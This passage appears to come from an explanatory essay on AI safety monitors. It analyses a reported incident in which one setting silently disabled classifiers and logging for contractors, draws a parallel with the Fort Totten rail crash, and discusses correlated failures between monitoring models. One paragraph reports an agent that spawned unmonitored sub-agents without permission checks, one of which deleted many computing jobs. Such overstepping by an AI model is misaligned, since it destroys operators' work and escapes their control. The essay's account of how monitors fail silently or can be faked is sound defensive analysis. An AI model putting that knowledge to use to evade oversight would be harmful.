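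The published accounts don't describe how Anthropic repaired the contractor platforms. In its 31 August post, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls address a similar mistake, but the post describes them as a response to the July incidents and doesn't mention the contractors. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

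### Who counts the traffic?

The rest of this analysis is inference from the published facts, not a finding by Anthropic. If every exchange had needed a clearance, none of the roughly 400,000 exchanges the contractors generated on an average day would have had one. Whether anybody noticed would have depended on where the traffic count came from.

| Source of the traffic count | Exchanges due a verdict | Verdicts | Faults |
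|---|---|---|---|
| The servers that run the model | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| The classifier system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model's servers, leaving out "internal" traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic could have made the count in the top row, since it later reported how many exchanges had taken place. The count would have had to come from outside the classifier system, which never processed the exchanges.

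The bottom row describes the easiest mistake to make. The internal-use setting presumably had a legitimate purpose, such as letting Anthropic's researchers study dangerous answers. A program that counts missing verdicts has to exempt those researchers, and the simplest way is to skip all traffic with that setting, which would have exempted the 50,000 contractors too. It would be safer to record "exempt" as a separate result and report the number for each group of users. A line such as "outside vendors: 400,000 exempt" would at least give somebody a reason to ask why.

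Each route also needs its own count. If Anthropic handled 400 million exchanges a day (an invented figure), the contractors' missing verdicts would amount to 0.1% of that total, and an engineer might attribute them to ordinary timeouts. A count for the contractors' route alone would show verdicts missing for 100% of exchanges.

Matching totals would not have been enough if the setting had made the software fill in a default verdict of "clear", because the contractors' traffic would then have had 400,000 clearances a day. Requiring the classifier's own hash of the text would have exposed those clearances as false.

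A gate that failed closed would have been harder to ignore, because it would have held every answer to a contractor from the first day and the vendors would probably have complained within hours. This works only if the internal-use setting doesn't turn off the gate as well. Somebody might have exempted the contractors on purpose, under pressure to get them working again. In that case the risk would have remained, but Anthropic would have known about it when it wrote the February report.

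A heartbeat from the classifiers would not have helped. They could have gone on sending it normally while they checked the public's traffic.

### Sending the test by the right route

A known-positive test from a contractor's account would have exposed the gap on the first attempt, because the classifiers would not have blocked the request. A working classifier would have blocked the same request from a public account, giving false reassurance about the contractors. An employee's account on the contractors' platform might also have misled the tester, who would have expected no block if employees were exempt for good reasons. The test account therefore has to go through the same set-up as a real contractor's.

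The tester also has to check what comes back to that account instead of relying on the classifier log.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to think of testing the route. A team that did not consider the platforms a risk in February probably would not have planted a test there. A list of routes based on the safety team's risk assessment would have left out the platforms too, so the list should come from the records of every account and platform that can reach the model. A traffic count from the model's servers doesn't need such a list, so it is the better defence against a forgotten route.

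The red-teamers were, in effect, sending known positives by the right route. Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of their transcripts, and working classifiers would presumably have blocked at least some of those conversations. Neither The Next Web nor the security blog mentions a red-teamer who reported the missing blocks. The red-teamers may have assumed that Anthropic had turned the classifiers off to find out what the model would refuse. Their messages could have tested the classifiers only if somebody had decided beforehand which ones should be blocked and then checked whether they were.

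The same transcripts give a rough idea of how suspicious the silence should have been. Excluding transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, Sonnet 5 flagged 440 over about 335 days, or 1.3 a day. If working classifiers would have raised flags at that rate, and the prior probability that they were off was 1%, the earlier formula for silent days raises that probability to about 99% after one week without a flag. If we count only the 62 transcripts that came from neither red-teaming nor Anthropic's staff, it rises to about 72% after a month without a flag.

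These percentages are probably too high, because red-teaming flags tend to come in bursts and Sonnet 5 may flag more than the classifiers would have. But the contractors' flags were missing for eleven months, long enough for anyone who tracked them separately to notice.

### A pair that never arrives

Running the classifiers on two opposite questions about each exchange would have made little difference, because the setting kept them from running at all. A gate that requires two outputs would have reported a fault when neither arrived. A program that only compares the outputs it receives would have received none and found no mismatch. A single required clearance would have exposed the gap just as well, with about half the computation.

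Complementary signals could have been more useful for checking the setting itself. One signal would be the platform's label for internal traffic. The other would use the company's account records to show whether the user works for an outside firm. Exactly one should be true. If a contractor had the internal-use setting, both would be true, and the first exchange would produce a fault, as when both contacts in a door switch are closed.

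The two signals would have to come from separate records. If the account system identified outsiders by reversing the platform's label, the signals would always be opposite, even when the label was wrong. The same happens when an installer produces the second signal with an inverter in the control cabinet. Even separate records could both be wrong, because contractors are hard to classify and two teams might both have listed them as internal.

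### Blocking and logging on one switch

There are good reasons to turn off blocking for some users, such as researchers who need to see a model's answers to measure how much it can help with a dangerous task. Turning off logging as well is harder to justify. One possible reason is that reviewers did not want to see flags from Anthropic's own teams, which accounted for 757 of the 1,197 transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged. They could have filtered out those flags by team and still kept a record of them.

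If the setting had turned off only the blocking, the classifiers would have kept running and recording flags. At the rate the review found, the first flag from a contractor would have arrived within about a day on average, and it would have shown the contractor getting an answer that the classifiers should have blocked. If the setting had turned off only the logging, contractors would still have encountered blocks.

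The shared switch also makes it much more likely that both protections fail together. Suppose blocking and logging had separate switches, and somebody wrongly turned each off on one route in a thousand, independently of the other. Both would be off on one route in a million, compared with one in a thousand when a single switch controls both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate channels.

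Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report listed real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate layers. But on the contractors' platforms, a single setting removed both the blocking and the flags that reviewers would have needed.

Separate switches would not show who had turned one off. A system that the setting can't disable should record who approved each exemption, and exemptions should expire, as a bypass of the gate should. If they had expired after a month, someone would have had to renew the contractors' exemption about ten times, and could have asked each time why outside workers counted as internal.

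The transcripts survived because their storage didn't depend on the setting. The security blog describes another incident, which left no monitoring record. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks because of some old instructions. One of them deleted many computing jobs, and Anthropic learned of the unmonitored agents only from the damage. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm it without a record.

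## Where does the comparison with wiring break down?

Anthropic's classifiers were not running on the contractors' platforms, but a fail-safe circuit can miss a danger even while it is carrying current. On 22 June 2009 a train on Washington's Metrorail system hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and emergency crews took 52 to hospital. The stationary train was on a track circuit that worked on the same principle as Robinson's, but the circuit showed the track as empty.

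### A false signal at Fort Totten

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), explains that a transmitter at one end of each track section sent a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal had the right strength and code, the receiver energised a relay, and the control system treated the section as empty. A train in the section or a broken wire released the relay, and the system then slowed or stopped any train approaching the section.

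At Fort Totten, the transmitter's power transistors were also producing stray pulses, known as parasitic oscillation. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails. They had the right code because the transmitter's coded signal drove them, and they were strong enough to keep the relay energised while a train stood on the track.

The fault became dangerous on 17 June, when a crew replaced a part that connects the equipment to the rails. The crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% for the receiver to register an empty track. In the NTSB's later tests, the pulses did not hide trains at 30% or 60% power.

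For the next five days the circuit missed almost every train. Undetected trains received a speed command of zero, but most coasted into the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June one train entered the faulty section at about 25 miles per hour instead of the permitted 45, and stopped inside it. The system then sent the train behind a command to accelerate to 55.

A test before the crash had wrongly suggested that the circuit worked. On 17 June, technicians laid a wire with about the resistance of a train's axle across the rails near the transmitter, and the circuit detected it. After the crash, the NTSB got the same result at that end, but the circuit failed to detect a wire in the middle of the section. In 2005, the transit authority had ordered tests in the middle after a similar failure nearly caused two collisions near Rosslyn station. None of the technicians the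 NTSB interviewed knew the new procedure.

The control room's software raised alarms about the vanishing trains, but it raised about 3,000 such alarms a week across the network and deleted each one after 60 seconds if nobody responded.

A live signal shows that a path is intact only if nothing else can imitate the signal. Suppose a developer tests the gate with a stand-in program that returns "clear" for every command, with the right hash and version, and forgets to remove it. Every clearance will look genuine although no model has judged anything. A more elaborate code doesn't help if the imitation comes from the same source as the real signal. A known-positive test would expose the stand-in, because the stand-in would clear a command that should be flagged.

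### Failures that nobody can list

The NTSB points out that fail-safe design depends on engineers foreseeing every catastrophic failure. A 1980 analysis for the transit authority traced how trains might collide but did not examine failures inside the track circuits. The manufacturer had seen parasitic oscillation before and considered it harmless.

Once engineers knew about the fault, they could look for it. By the end of 2009 they had tested 1,482 track circuits and found 82 with pulses in both transmitter and receiver, including eight where the pulses were strong enough to need correction. A burglar-alarm loop is even simpler. It can break, short, pick up stray current or change its resistance, and an engineer can calculate what the panel will measure in each case.

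Nobody can write such a list for a language model. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts ordinary faults, such as a late, wrong or absent value, with AI faults, such as an output that is a lie. A mistaken clearance has the same form as a correct one, and any accompanying explanation may be as fluent as the fail-plausible text in Wu's study.

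A judging model also has far more possible inputs than a two-rail checker. A checker for two pairs has four valid inputs, so an engineer can try them all. A command of 200 ordinary keyboard characters has more than 10³⁹⁵ possible forms, so any test of a judging model covers only a tiny fraction of them.

This makes the earlier formula for imperfect proof tests hard to use, because it depends on c, the share of failures a test can reveal. In the example with hourly tests and a yearly complete test, the average probability of failure is 0.9% if c is 95% and 9% if c is 50%. An engineer can estimate c for a valve from the known ways valves fail, but any estimate for a judging model is little better than a guess, and even the test treated as complete will miss some of the model's failures.

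### Gradual decline

A judging model's accuracy can fall as the work it monitors changes, even though the model itself doesn't wear out. For example, the agent may start using new tools, or its users may switch to a language the judge handles badly. Nothing breaks, and a valid clearance still arrives for every harmless command.

Suppose the monitor catches 95% of violations at the start of the year and 85% at the end. If it flagged 35 commands a day at first, it will flag about 31 by December. Daily counts around 35 would vary by about six in either direction by chance, so nobody is likely to notice the drop.

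Hourly known-positive tests could reveal the decline if the operator counted the misses. In a week of 168 tests, the monitor would miss about 8 at the start of the year and 25 at the end. But if the decline comes from new kinds of commands, the monitor will keep passing the old tests. The operator could also have people review a random 100 of the roughly 10,000 commands cleared each day. They would find a missed violation about once every 54 days at the start of the year and about once every 18 days by the end, so the review would be slow to reveal that misses had tripled.

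Electrical parts drift too, but engineers know what the right value is. Metrorail's manufacturer specified quarterly checks of the signal's frequency and power, and a technician could compare each reading with the specification. (The stray pulses escaped these checks because the procedure did not look for them.)

Railway engineers also have an easy way to find wrong decisions. After the near-collisions at Rosslyn, the transit authority's engineers wrote a program that searched old records for trains that the circuits had stopped detecting. If a section switched to "empty" less than three seconds after the next one became occupied, the circuit must have stopped detecting the train too early, because even a short train can't clear a section that fast. The NTSB notes that such a program can reveal a drifting circuit, but only after the circuit has missed a train.

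The program works because trains don't vanish, but no comparable law determines whether a command was a violation. Somebody therefore has to judge a sample of commands and keep adding new kinds to the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether the assumptions behind a safety argument still hold. A monitor's miss rate on recent test items would be a natural indicator.

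### Traffic outside the loop

If a builder adds a window to a house and nobody wires it into the alarm, the loop still measures 5,600 ohms. The contractors' platforms at Anthropic were like that window. The problem is generally worse in software, because routes to a model are harder to count than windows, and a developer can open a new one in minutes by copying an access key into a script.

The monitor's own records can't reveal such a route, so the company needs an independent inventory. The best sources are records kept for other reasons, such as invoices from model providers, lists of access keys and network logs. A rule like the one about vanishing trains does exist here, because a provider bills for text that some request sent or produced. If the invoice covers 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) and the gate recorded only 48.5 million, 3% of the usage probably took another route.

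Each source has gaps. An employee who pays for a chatbot with a personal card won't appear on the company's invoices, and a model that runs entirely on a laptop may leave no trace in the network logs. The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how much is missing from both, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

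Suppose the invoices show 40 routes and the network logs show 30, with 24 routes on both lists. The logs contain 24 of the 40 routes on the invoices, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all routes, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 routes. The two lists together contain 46, which leaves about four on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because a route missing from one list is more likely to be missing from the other.

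### Failures with a shared cause

A second monitor gives less protection against unforeseen faults if it shares components with the first. Both may use the same access key, prompt template or code for copying the agent's commands, and a fault in any of these can disable both. If each monitor fails to respond 1% of the time, both fail together 0.01% of the time only if their failures are independent.

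Engineers often describe shared failures with a number called the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of one channel's failures that disable all the channels at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the model to K. N. Fleming in 1975. If p is the probability that a single channel has failed, the probability that two have failed together is about

(1 − β)²p² + βp.

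The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers failures with a shared cause. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 0.11%, or 11 times the figure for independent monitors, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes.

| Shared fraction β | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
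| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 20% | 0.21% | 0.20% |

At a shared fraction of 10%, a third monitor adds almost nothing. Removing a shared access key would help more than buying another model.

A value of 10% isn't especially pessimistic, even for hardware. A checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% an industry handbook had given. The right value for AI monitors could be quite different, but these figures are a reason not to assume independence.

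### Models that make the same mistakes

Two language models may misunderstand the same sentence, a shared failure that wires don't have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

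Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not a beta factor. A monitor that answers only "violation" or "no violation" has one way to be wrong on each item, so two monitors that are both wrong about an item always give the same answer. An operator needs to know how often the second monitor misses a violation that the first has missed.

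Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that comes closer. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, it reduces to

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here means the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement assumes their errors are independent. Two models that are each 95% accurate should agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of items. If they agree on 95.25%, κ is (0.9525 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.5.

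When both judges have the same error rate, κ equals the correlation ρ in the earlier formula for two opposite questions. With an error rate of 1% and κ of 0.1, both are wrong on about 0.11% of items, which is almost the same as the beta-factor result. An operator could therefore measure κ on known violations and use it as a rough beta factor for missed detections. This estimate would not cover faults outside the models, such as a shared access key.

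Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation was justified, because accurate models tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Kim and colleagues similarly found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

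This is a concern when a monitor watches an agent built on a similar model. If the agent mistakes a backup folder for temporary files, the monitor may make the same mistake and approve the deletion. Choosing a monitor from another company may help, but perhaps less with each generation. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Both studies relied heavily on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now well behind the best ones, so the exact figures may not apply to current monitors.

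Confirming that two monitors are independent is also very difficult, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it isn't feasible for diverse channels in general. By the earlier 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that two monitors jointly miss fewer than 0.01% of violations would take about 30,000 test violations without a joint miss. This calculation assumes that faults occur by chance. A deliberate opponent is harder to handle because they can search for an input that both monitors miss.

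### Who checks the checker?

The monitor checks the agent, the gate checks that the monitor has answered, and an outside service checks that the gate's alerts can get through. Each checker can fail, which seems to call for another. If every checker were a language model, there would be no natural place to stop adding them, because the last would be as hard to verify as the first.

The sequence can end if each checker is simpler than the one before. The gate's `strict_check` function tests the verdict, the hash and the version before it clears a command. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations, and only one should lead to CLEAR. An engineer can try all eight in a few minutes, or prove that the program handles them correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same approach for AI systems in general, using a series of guards in which the last are simple enough to verify by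 conventional methods.

Bloomfield and Rushby's position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), is based on the same idea. They object to a shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and want engineers to concentrate on the whole system around the model.

A verified comparator can still act on a false signal. After the Fort Totten crash, the NTSB tested 15 safety-critical relays, including the one that had shown the track as empty, and all of them met their specifications. Likewise, the proof for `strict_check` would not rule out a stand-in program that sends it perfect clearances.

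A simple comparator also can't tell whether a verdict is right. A simple rule can replace the judgement for some actions, for instance by refusing any command that deletes files from the backup server, but no short rule can recognise every conversation that would help somebody build a weapon. Checking a monitor for that kind of danger ultimately depends on people, who have to decide what counts as a violation and write the test items, and who can make mistakes.
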